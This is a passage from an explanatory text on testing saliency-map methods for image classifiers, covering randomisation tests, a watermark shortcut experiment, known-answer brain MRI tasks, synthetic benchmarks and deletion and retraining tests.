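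Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 network, the network's new class scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones. A faithful map of that network should change little, so a complete change in the map would count against the method that produced it.

Binder and colleagues also found that the weight randomisation test ranked methods differently from a test of faithfulness, in which they blurred the most salient patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did better on the blurring test than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, although their maps had changed less under randomisation. The blurring test isn't decisive either, because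 blurring removes edges, and a map that merely traced edges might do well if the network needed them. They recommend using the weight randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modifications. One averages each map over noisy copies of the image, which reduces the advantage the test gives to noisy maps. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it doesn't need a similarity score.

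Researchers still use the original test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights greatly changed the maps of its new transformer, and concluded that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a method can pass the test and still produce wrong maps. If we reversed the ranking in every map, so that the least important pixel became the brightest, the rank correlation between any two maps would stay the same. The reversed method would therefore pass whenever the original did, even if the original maps were right and the reversed ones ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order.

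The weight test can therefore rule out a method whose maps don't depend on the randomised weights, provided the task gives the trained and untrained networks different things to mark, and the label test can rule out one whose maps don't depend on what the network learned from the labels. Neither test shows that a map marks the right region or that the network learned about the disease. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with a scanner artefact as well as with the disease, so the maps of a network that relied on the artefact would change too.

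### A watermark with and without a meaning

*Feature salience* compares working networks that have learned different things, a less extreme comparison than one with a network that has random weights. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 convolutional networks, one for each combination of five data splits and five sets of starting weights.

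The table shows the average AUC for every combination of training and test images.

| Training images | Tested with class-linked watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so those networks had learned the shortcut. The AUC of the networks trained on balanced watermarks stayed at 0.89.

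The researchers then made maps of every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods. Three were Integrated Gradients and the epsilon and alpha-beta versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The others were Gradient SHAP, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, and deconvolution, which resembles guided backpropagation. They took absolute values and calculated the enrichment of the watermarked pixels. These are the averages for dog photographs with the watermark:

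| Method | Trained on class-linked watermarks | Trained on balanced watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

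When the same photographs had no watermark, the enrichment of that area was between 0.97 and 1.24. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training had the highest values. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, the networks that used the watermark as a shortcut should have had the highest values by far.

The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in enrichment across all three kinds of training, depending on the method. The type of training explained only 2% or 3% of the variation between networks trained on class-linked watermarks and those trained on balanced ones.

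The edge filter in the last row adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. The result is zero where the image is flat and large at a sharp edge. The filter uses no network, yet it gave the watermark about as much enrichment as four of the five methods did for the networks trained on balanced watermarks.

Another experiment reversed the brightness coding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The photographs looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP and epsilon relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the enrichment of its area, even in the networks that relied on the watermark. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for both groups trained with watermarks. A researcher using these methods might therefore find the shortcut or miss it depending on how the file stores brightness.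 Deconvolution and alpha-beta relevance propagation still gave the watermark more importance, as the edge filter did.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks could learn that dark images tended to show animals and light ones vehicles, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when this stopped being true. For four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel mostly varied with the brightness of the test image, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

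### The horse classifier reconsidered

These results weaken the best-known success story for saliency maps, in which they revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag on the photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied an older type of image classifier, not a deep network. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its dataset carried the tag, and relevance propagation highlighted the corner containing it. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

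The edits to the photographs show that the classifier relied on the tag, and the watermark experiment doesn't cast doubt on that. It does undermine the broader lesson people drew from the case, that a bright tag on a map reveals a shortcut. For dog photographs, Integrated Gradients gave the watermark an enrichment of 1.80 when it was a shortcut and 1.64 when it was uninformative, too small a difference to see in a single map.

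There are several arguments in defence of the maps, two of them from the original study. First, Lapuschkin and colleagues also mapped a deep network on the same horse photographs. Its maps marked the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly changed its output. The maps therefore differed in the way the classifiers did, although the two classifiers were too different for a controlled comparison. Second, the researchers grouped similar maps across the dataset and found a shortcut that inspection by eye had missed. The deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue. This padding is much less conspicuous than a watermark, so conspicuousness alone doesn't easily explain the discovery.

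Some of the importance that *Feature salience* measured may also be faithful. A network trained on balanced watermarks may use the watermark as a suppressor variable, to recover what lies underneath. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. A faithful map should show such an effect, even if showing it doesn't help find shortcuts. Testing whether the measured importance is faithful would require comparing the watermark's importance in each image with the change in score when the watermark is added, and the study's main results don't include that comparison.

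The choice of methods and processing matters too. The researchers took absolute values, the same step that hid the effect of random weights on Integrated Gradients in Adebayo and colleagues' test. They didn't test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion, and used only one simple type of convolutional network. The 3% figure also somewhat understates the role of training, because the analysis pooled images with and without the watermark, and that difference dominated the total variation.

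All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it predicted the class. The difference was far too small to recognise in a single map, but it was consistent over many images. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can therefore learn more by comparing the network's maps with those of a control network than by inspecting them alone. The replies are strong enough to reject the claim that saliency maps never reflect what a network has learned, but they don't justify the common practice of reading one absolute-valued map as a list of what the network relies on.

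### Agreement between methods, architectures and training runs

Many researchers rely on agreement between maps instead of using a control. Martin and colleagues trained two-dimensional ResNets and vision transformers to recognise Alzheimer's disease from a single middle slice of the brain. They used separate networks for each of three slice directions. They liken saliency methods to reviewers who assess the evidence each network found.

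One study averaged the maps of everyone whom a network classified as having the disease, and kept the top 10% of pixels. Nine of its 11 saliency methods worked on both the ResNet and the transformer. For coronal slices, which show the brain from the front, the Dice overlap between the two networks' maps was 0.67 with LIME and 0.64 with the gradient. For sagittal slices, which show it from the side, there was little or no overlap with any method. The sagittal networks were also less accurate, with balanced accuracies of 66% and 69% compared with 79% and 75% for the coronal ones, so they may have learned fewer useful features that their maps could share.

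Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would have an average Dice overlap of 0.10. If the brain filled 40% of the slice and both maps stayed inside it, the average would rise to 0.25. The coronal overlaps are well above either figure, but they don't show that the maps reflect learning, because an edge filter would produce the same map for both networks and score 1. High agreement between architectures can result from insensitivity to the weights, so it is informative only for a method that has already passed a randomisation test on the same scans.

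Even then, the two networks may rely on the same shortcut. The patients were on average older than the healthy people, and if both networks learned to recognise age, their maps would both highlight its effects.

Agreement between methods on one network has another weakness. Martin and colleagues found similar patterns with guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, and note that these methods differ mainly in how they use the input. Three of the four multiply some version of the gradient by the image, or by its difference from a baseline:

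map = (x − x′) × gradient term

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, point out that the first factor doesn't depend on the network. They removed it from Integrated Gradients and repeated the weight test on Inception. The maps without the factor looked random from the third step on, while those with it still showed the image, and their structural similarity to the original was about twice as high. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor.

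A short calculation shows how much agreement the shared factor can create. Taking logarithms of the absolute values turns the product into a sum:

log|map| = log|x − x′| + log|gradient term|

If the first term has three times the variance of the second across the image, and the two are unrelated, then two methods with unrelated gradient terms will still have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 on this scale. In a ReLU network without biases, epsilon relevance propagation is equivalent to input times gradient, so those two methods are guaranteed to agree. In the two-channel example of a linear classifier, several methods also agreed, all favouring the suppressor variable.

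Agreement between methods is more informative when they work on different principles, as a gradient map and occlusion do. LIME's agreement across architectures is harder to interpret because LIME usually scores whole patches, so if two networks favour the same patch, their maps will overlap on every pixel in it. This may have contributed to LIME's high score in the coronal slices.

Seeds are the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Agreement across seeds shows only whether different training runs produce similar maps. A region that is bright in only one of five networks probably reflects an accident of that training run. The map may still correctly show what that network relies on, because Alzheimer's disease affects many regions together and networks can reach similar accuracy by relying on different ones. Martin and colleagues suggest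 this may explain the differences between their architectures.

| Maps agree across | Less likely explanation | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with different formulas, one network | A fault in one method | Conspicuous anatomy, a shortcut in the network |
| Architectures | A quirk of one architecture | Conspicuous anatomy, a shortcut in the shared scans |
| Seeds | An accident of one training run | Conspicuous anatomy, a shortcut in the shared scans, a fault in the method |

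### A protocol of four controls

Four controls can show how much of a saliency map's match to anatomy comes from training. Every control map has to go through the same smoothing, threshold and scoring as the trained model's map.

1. Random weights. Randomise the whole network, not just its top layers, and score its maps. Repeat this 19 times. If the trained network beats all 19, the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. When comparing the maps themselves, keep the signs and exclude the background.
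2. Shuffled labels. Retrain the network on shuffled labels until it fits them as well as the original network fitted the true ones. Shuffling labels only among scans from the same scanner preserves any link between scanner and diagnosis. The control network can then still learn that shortcut, and the comparison shows what the true labels add to it.
3. An edge filter. Filter the scan, treat the result as a saliency map and score it. Do the same with the unfiltered scan, because some methods follow brightness more than edges.
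4. Several seeds. Train at least five networks on the true labels and report the score of each one, not only the best or the average.

Suppose the hippocampus has an average enrichment of 2.4 over five seeds, with a range of 2.1 to 2.6. The enrichment is 1.6 with random weights, 1.7 with shuffled labels and 2.2 with the edge filter. Training on the true labels has raised the score, because even the lowest seed is above both control networks. But the edge filter, which uses no information about Alzheimer's disease, scores higher than at least one of the trained networks, so a score of 2.4 is poor evidence that a network has learned to recognise a diseased hippocampus.

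## Testing the saliency method on tasks whose answer is known

Randomising a network's weights can show that a saliency map depends on training, but not that the map marks the right place. To test that, researchers use known-answer tasks, in which they set up the prediction problem so that only one known part of the image contains the predictive signal. A network that predicts well must be using that part, so saliency anywhere else is an error in the saliency method rather than in the network.

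One way to build a task with a known answer is to alter or synthesise the images, for instance by drawing artificial lesions on brain scans. This gives researchers a lot of control, but a method that finds drawn lesions may not find real anatomy. Siegel and colleagues instead changed what the network had to predict, using unaltered scans of about 45,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers.

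### Measurements tied to one region

The raw volume of the hippocampus doesn't work as a target, even though the answer should lie in the hippocampus. Large heads tend to contain large structures, and ageing shrinks much of the brain at once, so a network could estimate hippocampal volume from the size of the ventricles. If a map marked the ventricles, nobody could tell whether it was wrong or faithfully showed what the network used.

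Siegel and colleagues removed this shared variation from ten measurements: the brightness of two deep structures, the volumes of four regions, and the thickness or surface area of four folds of the cortex. For each target, they collected up to 99 measurements of deep structures or 444 of the cortex, and left out any that described the target region itself. Principal component analysis condensed the rest into components p₁, p₂ and so on, each a pattern in which many regions vary together. They then predicted the target h from k of these components by linear regression and kept only the part that the regression could not explain:

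c = h − (β₀ + β₁p₁ + … + βₖpₖ)

The network had to predict c, the corrected measurement, from the whole scan. The researchers chose k by eye, picking the value that best confined the correlation between c and voxel brightness to the target region. The chosen k ranged from 15 for the volume of the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe. Of all the voxels significantly correlated with hippocampal volume, 11% lay in the target region before the correction and 90% after it.

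To check that the signal came from the target region, they blanked out that region and trained a new network on the altered scans. R², the share of the variation in a measurement that the network explains, fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate nucleus, another deep structure. It fell to 0.00 for seven of the other eight measurements. For the brain stem, R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so the network could still partly predict the measurement from other parts of the scan, and saliency outside the brain stem isn't necessarily an error.

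The other tasks were more realistic but less controlled. Two "artificial diseases" were each defined by a pair of corrected measurements. A person had the first disease if their gyrus rectus was large (above the 60th percentile) and their caudate nucleus was small (at or below the 40th). The researchers excluded people who fell between the two percentiles on either measurement. The networks for the two diseases classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. Labeling everyone healthy would have been correct about 75% of the time, so the networks had learned only part of each rule.

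Another network estimated the volume of each person's white-matter lesions, bright spots that become more common with age, and reached an R² of 0.93. Software-drawn outlines of the lesions served as the reference. Because the target was a raw volume, the network could also have used other signs of ageing, although reaching such a high R² without the lesions would be hard.

The last task was to predict a person's age, which has no known location in the brain. Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 regions by saliency and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. A random ranking would put about three of those regions in the top 17. This comparison measures only plausibility, so it can't expose a method's errors the way the single-region tasks can.

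### Which methods found the region

The main networks were 3D ResNets, a common convolutional design. The researchers took absolute values of each map, smoothed it slightly and kept the top 1%. Judged by relevance mass accuracy, SmoothGrad did consistently well and Grad-CAM poorly. Two simpler counts show how the methods failed:

- A map scored a hit if the target was among the three most salient regions, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance.
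- It gave a false alarm if saliency more than 20 mm from the target exceeded the 99th percentile of the saliency within that distance.

The table omits two of the ten measurements, the brain stem and the lateral ventricle. The range for relevance propagation covers four sets of rules.

| Corrected measurement | Hits, Grad-CAM (last layer) | Hits, SmoothGrad | False alarms, relevance propagation | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
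|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate nucleus, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

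Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't fully explain its misses. Earlier layers have finer grids, but moving back through the network lowered the average hit rate from 38% to 23%, then 14%, and finally to about chance. The best layer also depended on the target. Moving back one group of layers raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate nucleus from 84% to 8%. A researcher who didn't already know the answer would have had no way to know which layer to use.

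The 6% for the hippocampus matters for studies of Alzheimer's disease. If Grad-CAM can miss the hippocampus this often when the network depends on it, a map that doesn't highlight the hippocampus is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

Relevance propagation, by contrast, marked too much. It gave the fewest false alarms for the gyrus rectus, where R² was only 0.41, and many more for the caudate nucleus, where R² was 0.88, so poor predictions don't explain them. Passing relevance back through the network doesn't seem to be at fault either, because input times gradient, which is equivalent to using the basic propagation rule in every layer, performed well. So did DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline image, here the average brain.

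Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad over these two mainly because it needs no baseline. The baseline for input times gradient is in effect an image of zeros, which has no anatomical meaning. The results therefore support several gradient-based methods, not just SmoothGrad. A second convolutional architecture, DenseNet-121, showed the same pattern.

### Why the ranking reversed on photographs

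The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM and the usual rules for relevance propagation suit photographs better than brain scans. They tested the same methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using 7,769 object outlines as the reference. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM now scored well, and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly.

They attribute Grad-CAM's result to its use of the late layers, where a network trained on photographs has combined edges and textures into whole objects. A brain measurement may not need such a hierarchy. A white-matter lesion, for example, is a patch of unusually bright voxels, which an early layer could detect. Lesions and other subtle features may also be too small to show up on the late layers' coarse grid.

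For relevance propagation, they blame rules that researchers adopted partly because the maps traced objects clearly. The rules may shift relevance towards sharp borders, such as the edges of the ventricles, and exaggerate the effect of extreme brightness values. The rules also reduce or discard evidence that lowers the output. That may be harmless when the task is to locate a cat in a photo, but a network that predicts hippocampal volume needs evidence that the volume is small as much as evidence that it is large. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so the same problem may have contributed to its misses.

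The experiment doesn't separate these causes, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge for relevance propagation. The comparison with photographs also changed more than the type of image. An object outline isn't a known answer, because a network can recognise a boat partly by the water around it. The researchers also took absolute values for the brain maps but discarded negative values for the photographs. This may have put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, since its maps of photographs tend to be clearer with absolute values. The reversal is a good reason not to rely on a ranking from photographs, but the type of image may not have caused it.

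### Contradictory maps of multiple sclerosis

The choice of saliency method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from brain scans and applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and a matched group of healthy people. Multiple sclerosis often enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does, so a network might mistake the disease's effects for age. The researchers kept only the saliency that raised the predicted age and compared the two groups voxel by voxel.

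Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the area around the ventricles more importance in patients than in healthy people, which suggests that the network used the enlarged ventricles as a sign of age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient gave the same area less importance in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the effects of the disease. The difference remained after the researchers retrained the network from different starting weights.

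They argue that the two accounts can't both be true, but for some pairs of methods they could be. If the predicted age stops rising once the ventricles reach a certain size, very large ventricles can contribute a lot to the prediction but have a gradient of zero, which is the situation Integrated Gradients was designed for. A contribution map and a gradient map would then disagree without either being wrong. This can't easily explain DeepLift's result, because DeepLift measures contributions relative to an average brain and still agreed with SmoothGrad.

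The methods in SmoothGrad's group do better on the single-region tasks. These results don't show which methods work best for multiple sclerosis, because nobody knows how this network processes the ventricles.

### What blanking the region can't rule out

A known-answer task may not establish which regions are useful if the network can use suppressor variables, which don't predict the target alone but improve predictions made from other variables. Blanking the hippocampus showed that the rest of the brain can't predict the corrected volume on its own, but it could still improve the prediction when the hippocampus is visible.

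In a simplified version, the raw hippocampal volume is h = g + u, where g depends on general brain size, u is specific to the hippocampus, and the two are independent and have equal variance. The correction removes g, so the network has to predict u.

| What the network can see | Best prediction of u | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the brain only (g) | The average | 0 |
| Hippocampus only (h) | h/2 | 0.5 |
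| Both | h − g | 1 |

The prediction h/2 assumes that h and u have a mean of zero. The best network weights both sources equally, yet blanking the hippocampus reduces R² to zero. A faithful map of this network would also mark the rest of the brain.

In their supplement, Siegel and colleagues concede that saliency outside the target may reflect suppressors, but argue that in medicine a map should prioritise regions directly related to the target. This is a reasonable requirement, but it changes what the test measures, because a map that raises a false alarm may still describe the model correctly.

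SmoothGrad's clean maps don't prove that the networks ignored the rest of the brain. If the hippocampus fills 3,500 voxels and general shrinkage, g, is spread evenly over 1.4 million others, giving both the same total weight makes each outside voxel's weight 400 times smaller. The researchers kept only the strongest 1% of the map, which would hide most of that contribution. The ventricles reflect general shrinkage in a smaller region, so a network that relied on them should produce a visible gradient there. SmoothGrad's low rate of false alarms makes that reliance less likely and favours the view that relevance propagation was wrong. Blanking only the ventricles and, in a separate experiment, blanking everything except the target would test this more directly.

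The size of the blanked area is also uncertain. The method description gives a margin of 20 mm around the region, but the appendix gives 2 mm. If the hippocampus were a rod 40 mm long and 10 mm thick, adding a 20 mm margin would increase its volume about 43 times. Blanking such a large area couldn't show that the signal lies within 2 mm of the hippocampus, the boundary the researchers used for relevance mass accuracy. The false alarms are safer evidence, because they include only saliency more than 20 mm away.

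### Altered and synthetic images

Researchers who alter the images can control where the signal is, but the network may not use all of it and may also use other features. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, artificially enlarged the lateral ventricles in the scans of 3,027 healthy people by giving adjacent white-matter voxels the brightness of fluid. They altered none of these voxels in the youngest 5% of people, all of them in the oldest 5%, and a share that rose with age in everyone in between.

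The researchers trained one network to predict age from the altered scans and another to predict it from the originals. They then used seven methods to make saliency maps for 370 other people, and compared the maps with the average difference between altered and original scans. Integrated Gradients located the known features of ageing most reliably. Gradient SHAP, input times gradient and a masked gradient were less consistent, while the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM placed saliency outside the brain.

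This ranking partly reflects how the methods treat the background. The masked gradient is the plain gradient with everything outside the brain set to zero, so the two have identical values in the brain. Saliency outside the altered ventricles also isn't necessarily an error, because the scans still contained every natural sign of ageing, such as a shrunken hippocampus, and a map for a network that used those signs should highlight them. Comparing the two networks still shows whether a map responds to the added signal.

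In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) controlled the difference between the classes more tightly. They took brain slices from about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. Each slice had either only round lesions or only irregular ones, and a network had to classify the slices by lesion shape. Because the lesions' positions were random, only the shapes distinguished the classes.

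The researchers started from networks trained either on ImageNet or to recognise a person's sex from brain slices, then retrained some or all of the layers. Accuracy exceeded 90% except when they retrained only the earliest layers. They scored each map by relevance rank accuracy, the share of its brightest pixels that lay in a lesion. Even on 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly, the scores of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that any one patient's map is good.

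Networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate, but their maps were worse when the researchers retrained only the early layers. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain slices had better maps with every saliency method. A saliency method's score therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and a researcher can't assume that it will hold for a network trained differently.

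A low score can be due to the network rather than the saliency method. Every lesion in a slice is of the same type, so a network could classify the slice correctly after recognising just one of four lesions. If the lesions were equal in size, a faithful map of that network might score only 25%. The researchers observed that maps usually missed some of the lesions, but we can't tell from the score whether the method or the network missed them.

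Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used images with no anatomy at all. Each image was 64 pixels wide and contained shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background. They created four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape changes the strength of the background noise instead of being added to it.
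- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the combination task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they are both lighter or both darker than the background, or one of each.

Each task had three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape reveals some of the noise within the shape and can act as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They also scored four maps made without a classifier: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself.

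No method was best in every test. Most scores were lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, which is what the researchers expected to see if the methods mark suppressors. With smoothed noise, one of the edge filters outperformed nearly every saliency method on the moving and combination tasks. The filter had an advantage on the moving task because the researchers had made the shapes conspicuous enough for the networks to learn. On the moving task with smoothed noise, the two neural networks classified 99.5% and 100% of images correctly, but their maps differed greatly in quality.

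Clark and colleagues count only the shapes as correct, so marking a suppressor lowers the score even if the classifier uses it. Their results show how well maps find pixels related to the class, but are weaker evidence of whether maps are faithful to the classifier. Wilming, Budding and colleagues applied the same standard to linear classifiers and also found that most methods couldn't distinguish suppressors from important features.

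*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests networks that answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The reference can be the object the question asks about, or all the objects in the scene, since a network may need the others to identify it. The table shows relevance rank accuracy.

| Method | All correct answers | Correct answers, reference over 1,000 pixels |
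|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Relevance propagation scored highest on these scenes but produced many false positives on brain scans, which fits the suspicion that its usual rules suit objects with clear edges. The other methods came much closer to it when the reference region was large, so scores on large objects are of little help in choosing a method for lesions that fill 1% of an image.

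### From an engineered task to a diagnosis

Failing a known-answer task is more informative than passing one. If a method can't find the hippocampus when the target depends on it, the same fault could affect its maps of Alzheimer's disease. But a method that passes may still fail on a real diagnosis, because the diagnosis differs from the task in ways that affect the method.

One difference is that a psychiatric disorder may change much of the brain slightly, whereas the corrected measurements and artificial diseases each involve one or two regions, and the lesions stand out as bright spots. If a disorder altered half the brain, the top 1% of a map could cover at most 2% of the altered tissue, and which 2% might depend largely on noise. SmoothGrad's maps of individual people were already less sharp for white-matter lesions than for single regions.

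In real diseases, regions also tend to change together. Siegel and colleagues removed such relationships from their main targets because they couldn't otherwise have known which saliency map was right. Their tasks therefore can't test how well a method distinguishes regions that carry the same information, which is the usual difficulty in Alzheimer's disease.

The networks differ too. Siegel and colleagues trained on about 36,600 people for most of the brain measurements, whereas Jelitzki and colleagues trained their schizophrenia networks on 192. A network trained on so few scans may have much less stable gradients. Siegel and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks. In Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark, which had no known answer of this kind, SmoothGrad did poorly on a vision transformer and Grad-CAM did well.

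A network may also use information that the researcher didn't foresee. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* describes a collection of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. A researcher who assumed that the network must rely on the tumour would wrongly blame the saliency method for marking anything else. Blanking the region assumed to hold the answer and retraining the network, as Siegel and colleagues did, can reveal this problem. If the retrained network still predicts well, the task doesn't have the known answer that the researcher intended.

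Benchmarks can also become less informative as researchers develop methods on them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses the Tetris shapes and the artificial brain lesions. It tunes the settings of every saliency method on one part of the data, then scores the method on another. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but nobody can tune a method this way for a real diagnosis, where the correct map is unknown. The scores therefore show how well each method can do with settings suited to the task, and it may do worse on a patient's scan.

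Researchers can build the most relevant test from their own scans. Someone studying Alzheimer's disease could train two networks with the same architecture as the diagnostic network, on the same number of people, one to predict corrected hippocampal volume and the other corrected ventricular volume. If a method's maps don't distinguish these two networks, they can't show which structure the diagnostic network uses. Maps that do distinguish them give the researcher a reason to trust the method for that anatomy and amount of data, though not yet for a network that uses both structures at once.

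## Testing what the classifier relies on by changing the image

A saliency method can pass a known-answer task and still produce a wrong map for the network that makes the diagnosis. Nobody knows the correct map for that network, but researchers can change an image and see whether the score changes. If a map marks the hippocampus but removing the hippocampus from the image doesn't change the score, the map is probably wrong. It is hard, however, to remove a structure without adding something new to the image.

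### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test, like those used earlier to rank attention maps, removes the most salient pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A faithful map should give a small area. Suppose a network gives a scan a probability of 0.9. If removing the pixels a quarter at a time, most salient first, lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.275. If removing them in random order lowers it to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.5. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a larger area is better.

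The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four replacements on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. The "black" and "white" replacements were ten standard deviations below and above average brightness, more extreme than anything in the test scans. Attention masking leaves a patch out of the transformer's attention calculation, so no false brightness enters the network. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for 116 test scans.

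| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM looks barely better than chance with black patches, and HiResCAM slightly worse, but both are clearly better with attention masking. The black patches probably ruined the scan at the first step, whatever they covered. If a network gives every ruined scan the same three probabilities, the average probability of the correct class is exactly 1/3 when the classes are weighted equally. All the values in the black column are close to 1/3.

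A fair comparison between methods also has to account for the information each map is given. Grad-CAM maps are specific to one class, unlike plain attention maps. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over attention therefore came from being given the class to explain. The network was only 57% accurate, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

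### Retraining the network, or hiding the gap

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

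Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better saliency method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each level of deletion and compared the results with random deletion and an edge filter. The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, but a version that squares each map before averaging did far better. Squaring removes the sign of each value. Siegel and colleagues, who found SmoothGrad accurate on brain MRI, also removed the sign by taking absolute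 values, so the treatment of negative values may explain part of the disagreement.

Besides taking computing time, ROAR has the drawback that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. Suppose a network recognises Alzheimer's disease from the hippocampus alone, although the ventricles are equally informative. A faithful map marks the hippocampus. But after the researcher deletes the hippocampus from every scan, the new network can learn to use the ventricles, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been deleted, and suggest looking for a sudden drop at higher levels of deletion.

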